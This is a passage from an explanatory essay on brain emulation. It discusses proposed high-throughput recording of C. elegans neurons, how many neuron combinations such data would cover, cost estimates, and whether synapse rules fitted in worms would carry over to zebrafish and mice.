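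Narrow fluid channels would carry ten paralysed worms at a time under a microscope, which would image all their neurons about ten times per second. Coloured markers would identify each neuron. Afterwards, researchers would expand some of these worms to map their wiring and molecules. One setup could process about 50,000 worms a year.

Haspel and colleagues estimate that they need about 900,000 seconds of recording, for example 10 seconds from each of 90,000 worms. That is 250 hours, although their paper gives it as 250 days. One setup would need just under two years to process that many worms. They stress that the estimate is very uncertain because nobody knows how complicated worm neurons are.

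Their breeding scheme determines what such an experiment could find. If $n$ is the number of neurons in a chosen combination, the expected number of worms in which all of them are active is

$$90{,}000 \times \left(\frac{1}{150}\right)^n$$

| Combination | Average number of worms | Share of combinations never tested |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen neuron | 600 | Almost none |
| Two chosen neurons | 4 | 2% |
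| Three chosen neurons | 0.03 | 97% |

The data would cover single neurons very well. Most pairs would appear in a few worms, usually with other neurons active too. The model would have to infer nearly all the effects of three or more inputs, which is reasonable only if those effects follow from the effects of one or two inputs.

Ten seconds is also too short for slow signals. A modulator whose effect builds up with a time constant of one minute would reach only 15% of its full effect in that time. The plan leaves out learning, and recordings from paralysed worms would miss how body movement feeds back to the brain. Repeating the experiment in hungry and well-fed worms would double the number of animals, and every further state would add 90,000 more.

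Boyden and Körding emphasize molecules more. They suggest imaging and stimulating the worm's neurons first, then mapping the wiring and molecules of the same animals to learn how a cell's molecules produce its electrical behaviour. To find out what each molecule does, researchers could perturb it in living cells, study it in another type of cell, or predict its behaviour with a computer model. They would test the resulting worm model by removing an ion channel from both the model and a real worm and comparing the two. Boyden and Körding don't estimate how many experiments this would take.

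A complete worm project would cost much less than a mouse project. Zanichelli and colleagues list it among those that need $10 million or more. They estimate that emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and think it could happen within a decade.

### Would the rules carry over?

It is reasonable to expect some success because genes encode a cell's channels and receptors, and the same protein usually behaves similarly wherever a cell uses it. Neurons of the same type can also share parameter values, an assumption that worked well in the model of the fly's visual system.

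Large brains may even tolerate some errors better. If a neuron has 1,000 equal inputs and the function $f$ gets each one wrong by about 50% at random, the errors mostly cancel and the total is off by only about 1.6%. If $f$ instead makes every input 50% too strong, the total is also 50% too high. Researchers should therefore worry most about mistakes that affect a whole class of synapses, such as giving a receptor the wrong sign.

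The worm is a poor guide to some of those classes because its neurons mostly don't spike and it relies heavily on peptides. The receiving side of its synapses has about half as many kinds of protein as a mammal's, so a function fitted to worms would have no examples of many mammalian proteins. Even where the proteins match, there may be too few examples of a rare component to learn from. For instance, data from an animal without three-partner thalamic synapses can't be used to learn how those synapses behave.

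Variation within a cell type, such as that in the crab neuron's potassium conductances, is another difficulty. A molecular map could capture this variation if it measured the amount of each working channel, but not if it only assigned each neuron a cell type.

The slowly changing state of a cell, such as the chemical traces that a new taste leaves in a rat's cortex, may be the most serious problem. The right antibodies would make some of these traces visible, but researchers have to know which traces to look for. Learning rules are harder still to collect, because $f$ would have to predict how a synapse will change as well as how it responds now.

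In the fairest test, researchers would fit $f$ to some worms, then use it to predict the responses of other worms from their preserved tissue alone, without having seen those worms' recordings. The predictions should be more accurate than simpler ones based on either synapse counts or the average response of each cell type. If molecular data don't improve on the cell-type average, the extra staining isn't worth doing, and the map may not contain the individual differences that a simulation needs.

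Success in worms wouldn't settle whether the rules apply to mammals. Researchers should next fit $f$ to worms and flies and test it on a zebrafish, whose brain they can still record almost completely. After that, they could test it near the surface of a mouse's cortex, where they can record tens of thousands of neurons before mapping them. Each test should include perturbations, different internal states and learning. If $f$ predicted the effects of all of these in mouse tissue it hadn't been fitted to, researchers could reasonably apply it to the rest of the mouse brain. If it failed in the zebrafish, they would need to measure far more in mammals, where the physical limits on live recording are most severe.
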